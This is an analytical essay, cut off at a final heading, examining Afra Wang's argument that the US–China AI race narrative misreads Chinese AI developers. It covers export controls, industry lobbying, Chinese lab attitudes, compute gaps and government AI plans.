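# Afra Wang's critique of the US–China AI race narrative

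## Afra Wang and the race story she disputes

Afra Wang is a bilingual writer who covers artificial intelligence in China and Silicon Valley. In essays and reporting from 2025 and 2026, she argues that American AI policymakers, and many people who work on AI safety, misread what Chinese AI developers want and how they see themselves. She mainly disputes the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach decisive AI first and that the winner gains lasting dominance.

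American officials have cited that claim as a reason both to restrict chip sales and to loosen regulation. It also shapes the debate about safety. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson writes that he often hears the same argument: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, it cannot slow down unless China does, China will not, and therefore America cannot. Many of the people who defend American strategy to him this way begin by saying that they are not experts on China.

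Wang finished high school in China and went to the United States for college, she told Kaiser Kuo in the podcast interview *Afra Wang on "The Morning Star of Lingao"* (2026). An old contributor page at ChinaFile, an online magazine, also lists a master's course in international history at Columbia University. She worked in AI, media and crypto in Silicon Valley for five or six years (her biographies differ). In her first job she managed content and user growth, adjusting a recommendation algorithm and watching that day's revenue change. She now writes Concurrent, a newsletter about AI in China and Silicon Valley, and co-hosts CyberPink, a Chinese-language podcast on popular culture. She has held fellowships at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and at the Roots of Progress Institute, which supports writers on technological progress. Her essays for the second fellowship are about AI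 competition between the US and China, according to the institute's profile, *Afra Wang*.

She described her method to Kuo as an effort to "deeply, contextually translate" the mental frameworks of Chinese technologists for Western readers. She tries to convey the assumptions that make a remark sensible to the person who makes it, and sometimes she finds that the Western question rests on odd assumptions of its own. In another podcast, Made in China Journal's *Dancing in China's Digital Space* (2026), she objected that the question "Can China innovate?" presupposes a lone genius tinkering in a Californian garage. She preferred the account of Brian Arthur, a theorist of technology, who describes invention as solving problems with existing pieces. By that standard, people in the China she grew up in seem to have had decent training as inventors, because they made do with pirated and half-translated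 software. She treats the AI race similarly, since anyone who asks who is winning assumes that there is a finish line.

She draws on interviews, site visits and the books that people in the industry read. In *Topology of "China AI"* (2025), for instance, an engineer she calls H explains why a Chinese boss can leave building a data centre to specialists while Elon Musk has to deal with each bottleneck himself. Such conversations show what engineers believe, or at least what they will tell a visitor, but they are poor evidence about secret state programmes or what a lab would do with ten times the chips. Wang also told Kuo that she is "really sensitive to vibes" and is not a technologist.

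### The argument for a race

Spelled out, the race narrative has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, is near.
2. The first country to reach it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
3. China is racing to get there first.
4. So the United States must speed up its own AI development and deny China the chips it needs.

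The US pursues denial through export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Biden administration introduced sweeping controls in October 2022, and the limits have changed since. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 processors in return for a 25% fee, a decision that Babic and Wong discuss in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026). In June 2026 the government also put Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls, which it later removed, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*.

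The argument fails if any of its premises is false. If AGI is decades away, there is no hurry, and if leads in AI erode quickly, coming second is bearable. If China is not racing, American companies are racing one another.

The best-known defender of the argument is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He warns that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente strategy". As the journalist Yi-Ling Liu summarises it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian states could then either convert to liberal democracy and share in AI's economic benefits, or confront a militarily superior bloc.

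According to a speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, the focus is on chips because more computing power makes better AI and the United States is well placed to control that input. The speaker also said that progress is exponential, so a system that seems only adequate today may soon be extremely good. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, thinks the controls have already slowed the growth of China's chipmaking significantly.

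Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, defends the controls without relying on AGI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalls that officials justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons, cryptologic modelling and other uses of advanced chips. He calls the policy long overdue "independent of AGI considerations". Refuting the race story may therefore not be enough to defeat the case for the controls. Even if all three premises were false, a government might still not want to sell a rival the chips for weapons design.

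Critics often reply that controls drive China to make its own chips. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the same White House, answers in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that Beijing had already learned that lesson when the first Trump administration acted against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. He also challenges anyone to name an industry in which keeping China "addicted" to American products has worked.

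### Who gains from the story

Wang spends little time on these arguments and is more interested in why people keep repeating the story. In *Mandate of AI* (May 2026), her main essay on the subject, she writes that Silicon Valley learned early how quickly it could get its way by "selling Washington a race with China". She says export control has become "the orthodoxy", the politically safe position.

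She also objects that the story leads people in San Francisco and Washington to reduce China to computing power, parameter counts, benchmark scores, chip stockpiles and releases of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An analyst could track all of these and still not know what a Chinese lab is trying to do.

Wang relies on Liu for the history of the lobbying. She takes the "open secret" that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done from Liu's article. The quoted words are from Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America.

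Liu's history supports Wang's argument about regulation. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran similar advertisements in 2025 and campaigned against state AI laws.

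Companies have also used the race to ask for money and favours. Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up; one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to roll back copyright restrictions on training data.

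Liu traces the export controls largely to a few officials and the institutions around them. The officials included Buchanan, Chhabra and Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the think tanks that shaped the administration's views. These people had their own reasons to fear AGI, and Liu allows that some advocates of the race story sincerely believe it. The industry was also divided over the controls. Anthropic pressed for tighter ones, while Nvidia called them "misguided" and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft pushed back against strengthening them. Nvidia makes the chips and stood to lose customers, so it can hardly have promoted the race story to bring about the controls.

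The best evidence for Wang's account is probably the change from Biden to Trump. Biden's officials feared that China would reach AGI first, so they cut off its supply of chips. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction, and David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, said that winning meant a world running on American technology. Sacks thought it better for Chinese systems to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Key officials no longer held the original fear about AGI and had reversed the conclusion about chips, yet they still spoke of a race with China, probably for other reasons.

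Those reasons can be political as well as commercial. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told Robert Wiblin that "China bad" had become one of the few things people in US policy could agree on. Politicians could therefore support a measure that hurt China without agreeing on its purpose.

Liu discloses that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's primary funder and supports the centre where she is a resident journalist. She also says the foundation helped shape a policy she criticises, so the tie does not obviously favour her thesis.

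But even if Wang and Liu are right about every lobbyist's motives, China could still be racing for AGI, so testing the race story requires evidence about what China is doing.

### Can a false race become a real one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk and co-wrote the research behind Liu's article, calls the race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Liu warns that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. When the United States accelerates and withholds chips, Beijing concludes that dependence is dangerous and that AI may be decisive after all, so it spends accordingly. American analysts then cite that spending as proof of the race.

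There is some evidence for the early steps, though part of it is a single anecdote. Samm Sacks, a New America fellow, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) adds that Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to push harder for a self-reliant chip supply, though Chhabra would say they already had it.

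Babic and Wong compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Both outcomes are stable, because each hunter does best by doing what he expects the others to do, so mistrust alone can ruin cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so trusting a rival more doesn't change the best choice. Which game the two countries are in depends heavily on the second premise. If the first to AGI does win permanent dominance, each country will be tempted to defect however much it trusts the other, and the prophecy argument is much weaker.

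The argument also poses a problem for the critics, because if the prophecy is coming true, evidence that China was not racing in 2024 or 2025 becomes outdated. In September 2026, Thompson already described the claim that China was not "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI is coming, as something experts insisted on "for a long time".

Other critics of the race narrative use different evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, dispute the third premise using Chinese policy documents, in which they find no sign of a Manhattan-type project for AGI. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience of China, disputes the second. On the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls the idea that China will not slow down if America does "complete BS". In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026),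 he argues at greater length that AI has no single threshold to cross and that leads do not last, citing America's nuclear monopoly, which ended after four years. He grants that export controls serve legitimate security purposes and that officials may know things the public does not.

Graylin and Wang disagree about the size of the gap between Chinese and American AI. Graylin says China's lag has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three while export controls tightened, which suggests the controls are failing. Wang cites an estimate of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI and thinks the gap may be widening. Her figure fits her view that Chinese labs do not see themselves as America's equals, but defenders of export controls could also cite it.

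Wang adds firsthand reporting on the people building AI in China. In April 2026 she toured labs in four Chinese cities, the only member of her group who had grown up in the country. Some of her reporting complicates her case. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), she describes Alibaba's chief executive devoting an entire speech to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

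Wang also goes to places that a policy analyst would not think to visit. For *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026), published in New York Magazine, she sat in a living room outside Hangzhou while ten professionals in their twenties learned to build websites and apps with AI. The first lesson was how to get around OpenAI's block on users in China. Wang found a good deal of dread beneath the enthusiasm for AI in China. People feared going under in the country's next round of industrial upgrading.

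## Do Chinese AI developers think they are in a race?

In *Mandate of AI*, Wang writes that AI people in China "simply don't think about the race at all". She bases this on a nine-day trip, which Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) dates to 26 April–4 May 2026. For the trip, SAIL Media took a group of AI writers, researchers and podcasters to almost every major Chinese lab in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Their hosts included DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud division and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

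Wang also claims that almost nobody in these labs considers China a "near-peer" of Silicon Valley, a term from international relations for a rival of almost equal strength. She says some Chinese scholars of great-power competition are fond of the term. But a lab can think it is far behind and still be racing. Wang's observations mostly show that Chinese researchers feel behind, and they provide much less evidence that those researchers aren't racing.

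### What the visitors saw

Every researcher the group met used Anthropic's model Claude through some workaround, because it is officially unavailable in China. Almost every lab put coding ability first, partly because competition between OpenAI and Anthropic over coding had defined the frontier. Most of the labs showed the visitors screenshots of Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang or another Silicon Valley figure praising a Chinese model.

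DeepSeek had released its V4 model just before the trip. V4 could read a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and was better at coding. Wang thinks the industry would have been talking about these advances a year earlier, but nobody she met was comparing V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Mythos. Online, people were studying Anthropic's 245-page report on Mythos to work out how advanced the model was, since they couldn't access it.

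The labs said they wanted Nvidia chips for computing power. One founder told Wang that companies have to buy Huawei's, then added, "But we don't use Huawei chips." Another said the best talent was still leaving China. The country's strengths, such as abundant electricity and a steady supply of engineers, hardly came up.

Nathan Lambert, an American who works on open models, was in the group and formed a similar impression. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he describes the Chinese companies as ideal "fast-followers", partly because their researchers will do unglamorous work and give up their own ideas to improve the final model. He also found that they had not picked up the cut-throat geopolitical talk he knew from the US. His account differs from Wang's on Huawei. He reports that people spoke well of its chips for inference (running a finished model for users) and that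 many labs had access to them.

### What hosts tell foreigners

Lambert and Wang heard the same hosts, so his agreement adds little to her evidence. In China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, another member of the group warns that the people they met were doing their best to make a good impression. The visitors met only a few people at each company, and some meetings took place in conference rooms too formal for sensitive questions. The Beijing News then covered the trip as a demonstration to foreign experts that China could innovate. It quoted an unnamed source the group had met as saying that, apart from top American companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, "our experience in technical practice is ahead of these visiting scholars". The source also called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

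Wang knows that her hosts were careful. When the group asked researchers about their ambitions, they kept giving the same modest answer, that they wanted AI to replace them. She calls this "the wisdom of what not to say" in front of Westerners who might write it down. The same caution would lead a host to keep quiet about beating America, which would be especially awkward to mention to American guests. Under Lambert's post, a commenter who claimed to work at one of the labs objected that tribalism between Chinese labs is real and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor.

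### What they tell one another

Chinese AI leaders have also assessed their position when speaking to Chinese audiences. At AGI-Next, a summit held by Tsinghua University and the Beijing AI company Zhipu on 10 January 2026, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie said that open releases might make people think China had surpassed America, but the gap "might still be widening" because most American models are closed. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) has an abridged translation of the summit.

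The moderator asked Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called the question dangerous but eventually said 20%, which he thought very optimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives his estimate as less than 20%. He estimated that America had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said American labs invest a huge amount of it in next-generation research, while his own team used most of its computing power to meet delivery requirements.

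Wang is probably right that few people in Chinese labs see themselves as near-peers. But Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the chance of a Chinese lead was "quite high" and cited the country's advantages in electricity and infrastructure. These are among the strengths that no one mentioned in Wang's meetings, so some of the inferiority complex she noticed may have been politeness towards guests.

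The panel fits less well with her claim that AI people don't think about the race. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked what it would take to go from "followers today to leaders in the future", and the panellists answered him at length. He ended by calling for more capital and computing power for China's AGI industry. But nobody in the translated discussion talked about gaining lasting dominance over the United States, which is what the winner gets in the race narrative.

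Minutes leaked in July 2026 from a private four-hour meeting between investors and Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, give a similarly mixed picture. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he didn't sound as if he was racing against time. He expected America to keep its lead for now, and his researchers apparently rarely work overtime and choose their own projects for about half of their working time. Yet he also spoke of a "historic mission" when discussing how China would escape its dependence on foreign hardware. He had said earlier, according to Telangana Today's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, the new face of AI*, that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever.

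Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang also told the investors the biggest gap with the US "lies in resources", by which he meant computing power more than talent or technology. Liang was asking them for money at the time. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that, days after the comments went viral, DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its next funding round. Liang was reportedly furious about the leak, so outsiders are unlikely to hear him speak that freely again soon.

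DeepSeek's behaviour also looks more competitive than Liang's tone. Until spring 2026 the company had relied entirely on him for funding. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported in The Information that Mythos had "spooked" it into raising $7.4 billion. If so, DeepSeek was competing with Anthropic, regardless of its researchers' working hours.

### How far behind they are

The seven-month gap that Wang cites is the average by which Chinese models have trailed the best American ones since 2023 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, rather than the gap at the time of her trip. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That comparison is not between countries, but the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so it gives little support to her suspicion that the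 gap is widening.

A later Chinese release is also evidence against it. In July, ten weeks after the trip, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The model ranked third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

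Tang's worry still applies because such rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. If American companies hold back their strongest systems, the real gap is larger than the rankings show.

The gap in computing power is much wider, if Lin's estimate is even roughly right. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch expects that to grow to about 141,000 by early 2028. But Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia soon, because it is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its 2028 domestic supply of that memory, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

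Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips in inference and eight to ten in training. The gap is wider in training because training takes more raw computation and requires the whole cluster to keep exchanging updates. On these figures, DeepSeek's allocation of roughly 16,000 Ascend chips could plausibly serve its current users and do much of the refinement that follows a model's initial training. Huawei's announcements don't show that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for V4's initial training.

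Cunningham also notes that DeepSeek has run its models on older Ascend chips, so Wang's founder was describing one company, not the whole industry. For training, the founder's attitude still seems typical, since DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the preference for Nvidia to buggy and poorly documented software and predicts the preference will last at least a few more years.

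### Theft, skill and early gloating

Chinese labs have much less computing power than American ones but stay within months of the frontier, and many Americans explain this as theft. They usually accuse Chinese labs of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. H, the engineer at a large Chinese technology company, calls this "American Copeism" in his 2025 interview with Wang. He thinks that people who dismiss real engineering as theft hurt themselves, because they refuse to study the methods.

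H is hardly a neutral source, and he offers no evidence about how common distillation is. He may be right that theft does not explain all Chinese progress, but some labs may still copy more than they admit.

There is good evidence of original engineering, however. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds the account technically feasible. The model uses only about 48 billion of its parameters at a time, which reduces the computation needed, and Meituan's engineers divided the training across the cluster in six ways to make up for weaker chips. An American lab with plenty of Nvidia hardware needs such techniques much less. Despite this engineering, LongCat still performs below the leading models.

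H thinks both countries overlook a second explanation, China's enormous technical workforce. The core teams at DeepSeek or Qwen may have 100–200 people each, he says, much like their American counterparts. But China has far more people than North America to lay fibre, build data centres and run networks. This should help China build quickly, but it can't make up for missing chips. The advantage will matter more if Huawei can supply the chips or a change in American policy lets China buy them.

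Many in China misread America too, according to H. When Meta's superintelligence effort ran into trouble, they decided that Meta's AI was finished. Wang adds in a note that American media gloated as well. H thinks they underestimate the depth of Silicon Valley's talent and how quickly new companies replace those that stumble. They also treat DeepSeek's success as a conclusive victory. Yet before that success, in early 2025, top professors had told him they despaired of closing the gap in software.

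Within about 18 months, Wang and her sources recorded despair, overconfidence and then an inferiority complex. Some of the variation probably reflects differences between commentators and lab researchers, but a mood that can change this fast is weak support for any policy meant to last years. People who gloat over Meta's setbacks are also tracking who is ahead, which is hard to reconcile with never thinking about a race. H predicts that American innovation will stagnate once "the race enters marathon territory", though Wang edited and translated the conversation heavily, so the word "race" may be hers.

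### Feeling in a race and being in one

Chinese labs may feel the most pressure from other Chinese labs. Almost every team on Wang's trip admitted being scared of Doubao, the chatbot made by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. But the labs also compete with American companies for customers. Foreign demand now drives their growth, and a rising share of their revenue comes from outside China, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

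Governments can also compete through engineers who don't think about competing. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that Xi Jinping told the session on 25 April 2025 that China had to "win superiority in the field of AI" and master core technologies such as advanced chips. The official English version is blunter. In *Xi urges sound AI advancement*, a report in the state-run China Daily, Cao (2025) writes that the nation strives to "gain first-mover advantage, secure competitive edge".

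The same speech called for safeguards, international cooperation and a focus on applications. Xinhua's summary mentions neither AGI nor the United States. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, concludes that China has a different theory of how to win at AI, based more on widespread adoption and steady improvement than on a single breakthrough model. It leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a shortage of chips.

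Some of Wang's own reporting is evidence of state rivalry. If companies must buy Huawei chips they don't use, the most likely reason is that the government wants a domestic alternative to Nvidia. She also reports that DeepSeek's lead investor was a national fund that was created to finance semiconductors and had never invested in a large-model company.

Wang also argues in the same essay that the Chinese state decides what AI is for and the companies merely build it, which is more awkward for her case. If she is right, the researchers are the wrong people to ask whether China is racing, because they could sincerely have no interest in geopolitics while the government used their work to compete.

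Chinese developers' attitudes still count against one version of the race story, in which China is in a national sprint to reach AGI first. Such a sprint would need these labs, and their leaders would probably show some urgency about beating America. Liang, who does want AGI, told his investors that he expects to remain behind for now. Buchanan's case for export controls doesn't depend on such a sprint, so these attitudes don't undermine it.

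## What China wants from AI

Wang bases her case against the race narrative partly on the mood in Chinese labs. She also thinks most Chinese technologists and officials want something different from AI than Silicon Valley does. If she is right, the race narrative is wrong about China's goal as well as its pace.

### The AGI faith gap

In *Topology of "China AI"*, her 2025 interview with H, Wang said that few people in China seem to believe in AGI, by which she meant superintelligence. She thinks Chinese founders who use the term are probably after prestige or government subsidies. In Silicon Valley, by contrast, she says believing in AGI has become a form of "tribal membership". She calls this difference the AGI faith gap. She says people in China usually ask whether a product can ship, make money or serve strategic objectives. In a public square at a government-led AI accelerator in Shanghai,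 she saw many human-sized signs with AI buzzwords on them, one of which was "AGI".

H agreed. He could think of perhaps one person in the industry who was truly committed to AGI, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, and cited the company's engineering as evidence. He said Liang is certain that AGI must be "sparse" like the human brain, which learns and reasons on very little energy. DeepSeek therefore builds "mixture of experts" models, which, like LongCat, use only some of their parameters at a time, and stores numbers at low precision to save computation. This suggests that Liang's belief affects what DeepSeek makes, although a company short of chips would want the same savings whatever its founder believed.

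In *Mandate of AI*, Wang notes that, like Liang, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yan Junjie of MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, have publicly claimed to be building towards AGI. She describes the Chinese vision of AGI there as human-level intelligence. A founder could sincerely want that and still think superintelligence is a fantasy, so her two essays are easier to reconcile than they look.

Wang called a speech on superintelligence by Alibaba's chief executive a "breakthrough" and thought Chinese companies might start to offer the world technological prophecies of their own. She contrasted it with the five weeks she spent among Chinese start-ups and innovation parks, where AI seemed to be everywhere "but also nowhere real".

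Wang's suspicion about motives also applies to Americans, as Altman's request for billions showed, but there is some reason to expect such motives to be more common in China. She writes in *The China Tech Canon* that people in Chinese technology sometimes parse policy documents line by line, and that official slogans become company slogans overnight.

The same essay weakens the cultural part of her explanation. She had told H that Silicon Valley's faith resembles the ideas of the writer Kevin Kelly, who sees technology as an autonomous force with its own direction, while Chinese technologists treat technology as a tool. But by her own account, Kelly has a niche following in America and is very popular in China, where the creator of WeChat made Kelly's books required reading for staff. Yang Zhilin says *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the physicist David Deutsch, shaped his thinking about language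 models. If Chinese technologists know such books well, unfamiliarity with the ideas can't explain why so few of them believe in superintelligence.

### Self-improving software or working robots

Wang takes a second contrast from the researcher Zilan Qian. People in Silicon Valley imagine recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round of improvement. This could happen almost entirely inside data centres. Chinese thinking tends towards embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot, a car or another machine.

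Wang concludes that an AI working in a factory or a hospital remains an instrument, and that "instruments are easier to fold into a state plan". In Wang's view, a self-improving AI instead has a future of its own, and the lab that builds it becomes its steward.

Her most vivid example is Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou that she visited on her April 2026 trip. Other AI companies had kept the group in conference rooms, but Unitree took them straight to its demonstration hall. A G1 humanoid, about 130 centimetres tall and weighing 35 kilograms, danced towards them, doing disco, then ballet, then an imitation of a clumsy robot from old science fiction. Wang could hear its joint motors crack, and she felt something close to awe. When asked why he builds humanoids, the founder, Wang Xingxing, said that it makes money. By May the company had filed for a share sale in Shanghai, hoping to raise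 about $610 million.

In 2023 China's industry ministry said that humanoid robots would probably be the next disruptive product after computers, smartphones and electric vehicles. Local governments, investors and suppliers rushed into the industry, which reminded Wang of electric cars around 2017. She found the robots still had few real uses, although in Beijing she watched one take over-the-counter drugs off pharmacy shelves.

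In this example, the ministry wants an industry and the founder wants revenue, and neither needs to believe in AGI. But in 2025 Wang had recalled the same founder talking with "burning idealism" about terraforming the Earth with robots, and H had grouped him with Liang as one of a few mission-driven founders. He was about to sell shares and had good reason to say that his product makes money, so his answer isn't strong evidence about what he hopes robots will become.

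*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that China also sees embodied AI, such as robots, drones and vehicles, as a critical pathway to AGI, while many Western scientists and companies think language models are more promising. On this view, the US and China are in the same race but have chosen different routes. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that embodied AI could help China with its sluggish economy and ageing population. It adds that leadership in the field could, in theory, also strengthen China militarily and put it ahead in the race to AGI.

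ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the contrast in almost the same words as Wang, but complicates it by reporting, as she does not, that more and more Chinese scientists also consider self-improvement a promising path to AGI. They expect it to require interaction with the physical world, whereas Silicon Valley expects a rapid explosion in software. The article adds that this vision seems to come from the bottom up, unlike a Manhattan Project.

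A ChinaTalk reader cautioned that China is not neglecting coding agents or base models, and that nobody yet knows whether AGI needs physical experience. Wang's trip supports the first point, since almost every lab she visited put coding first. Because an AI that improves itself will have to be very good at writing code, the labs are building much of what the Silicon Valley route requires, whether or not they believe in it.

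### The official plans

Wang cites two government documents, the AI Plus plan and the 15th Five-Year Plan, to support her picture of AI as an instrument. She dates the AI Plus plan to September 2025, though the State Council, China's cabinet, published it in late August. The plan calls for AI agents and new smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026. Wang says both plans explicitly address AI's effect on work, and she quotes the goal of "accelerating empowerment across all industries".

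China's government measures success by adoption, so it probably does want AI mainly as a tool for upgrading the economy. But the 2026 Five-Year Plan also mentions AGI. As ChinaTalk explains, the Chinese term could safely be read as "general-purpose AI" when Beijing used it in 2017. The 2026 plan lists the term separately from general-purpose large models, so it may now mean something more ambitious.

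One mention of AGI in a policy document is weak evidence of a national race to build it. But it makes the faith gap harder to measure, because founders who borrow official slogans now have another reason to say "AGI".

### Many circles and many governments

Afra Wang's claim that the state decides what AI is for sounds close to a view she rejects, that one government commands one industry. In *Learn to Love Engineers* (2026), her review of Dan Wang's book *Breakneck*, she praises him for not treating everything in China as an extension of the state. She also accepts his description of China as an "engineering state", always trying to build and transform. She writes that the same impulse produced both Guizhou's bridges and the one-child policy.

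H gave Wang a more detailed alternative. He divides Chinese AI into seven overlapping circles:

- academic bodies and national laboratories
- big technology companies
- industry institutions, many of them government-led, that set standards and certify products
- large research institutes
- open-source foundations
- start-ups and their investors
- DeepSeek, which he treats as a circle of its own.

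People who belong to several circles connect them. H thinks this produces more variety than the American system but makes it harder for companies to act together. In the United States, companies can organise around a dominant company at each level of the industry. In China, officials negotiate with the various interests and then tell everyone which direction to invest in for the next year. On this account, the government matters so much partly because the industry is divided.

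The government is divided too. Liang comes from Guangdong but based DeepSeek in Hangzhou, in another province. During the 2025 Spring Festival, Guangdong sent representatives to his home town, and H took the visit as a reproach to Liang for not building the company in Guangdong. The provincial Party committee later held meetings about why the province had missed out on him.

Wang had heard that ministries seemed to oversee leading AI companies directly. H said that leading companies in any Chinese industry have direct channels to ministries, and that this is not the state intervention Westerners imagine. Officials have learned, he said, that if you "grip too tight" you kill what you are holding. But he also said that DeepSeek needs approval from the propaganda department of Hangzhou's Party committee for its external communications, which he explained as the city's way of binding a prized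 company to itself.

Wang's *China OS vs. America OS (2026 version)* covers funding in a March 2026 conversation with Du Lei and Hua Han, two former engineers who now invest in the San Francisco Bay Area. Du compared China's local governments to Silicon Valley's biggest venture capital firms, with Shanghai as Sequoia and Hangzhou as Benchmark. He said a city that backs a company can give it subsidised computing power and access to government data. In return, the city expects local registration, investment and taxes, which discourages other cities from investing in the same company.

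Hua found the picture "more fluid" than that, since cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen do cooperate. But he gave national strategy a larger role. Following *Breakneck*, he argued that the state tolerates brutal competition while China is trying to secure a strong global position in an industry, then pushes the surviving companies towards consolidation and profit.

AI safety researchers in London have told Wang they fear that countries such as Indonesia and Singapore will build national systems on Chinese open-weight models and that Beijing will later exploit their dependence. In the conversation, she calls this fear partly right, because local governments heavily subsidise open releases. But she says the companies want profits and will stop releasing open models "the moment open source stops working". Hua also thought talk of the Chinese government playing "4D chess" was "far too totalizing",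 though he called US–China competition real.

Wang's point makes a long-term plot less likely, but depending on Chinese models would still be risky. A country that had built its systems on them could be in trouble if the companies stopped releasing new ones, even if they stopped purely for money.

Hua also offered an economic reason for China to put AI in factories. A senior engineer in Silicon Valley typically earns $200,000 to $300,000 a year, so an AI agent that does 30% of the job saves a lot of money. Chinese office workers earn much less, so automating the same work saves less, and the better opportunities are in manufacturing. Wang's example was a luggage company whose AI scans each cowhide for flaws and calculates how to cut it with the least waste. If Hua is right, wages and factories may explain much of China's preference for practical AI, without any deep difference in beliefs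 about technology.

### Too neat a contrast

Leon Liao, who writes a Substack newsletter, made a related objection in a comment on the conversation. He thought "China OS vs. America OS" made the two countries' characters seem too fixed, with America naturally driven by capital and China by local governments. He pointed out that the United States has recently moved towards industrial policy and state direction, while Chinese AI is full of speculation and rivalry between platforms. He considered market forces in Chinese AI "far stronger" than competition between local governments. He also thought the latest results from MiniMax and Zhipu showed open-weight models becoming a real business.

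In her reply, Wang thanked him for "so many great points on the shortcomings of this piece", but she didn't say which points she accepted or revise the argument.

Some of Liao's criticism applies to Wang's guests rather than to Wang. Du made the comparison with venture capital, while Wang insisted that the companies were out for profit. But the objection fits *Mandate of AI* well, where Wang rejects talk of a "Chinese engineering temperament" as culturally essentialist, then writes that industry defines the future in Silicon Valley and the state defines it in China. Replacing a difference in temperament with a difference in political systems is an improvement, but it still accounts poorly for American officials who block chip sales and Chinese founders who seek foreign customers because they need the money.

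### Power without superintelligence

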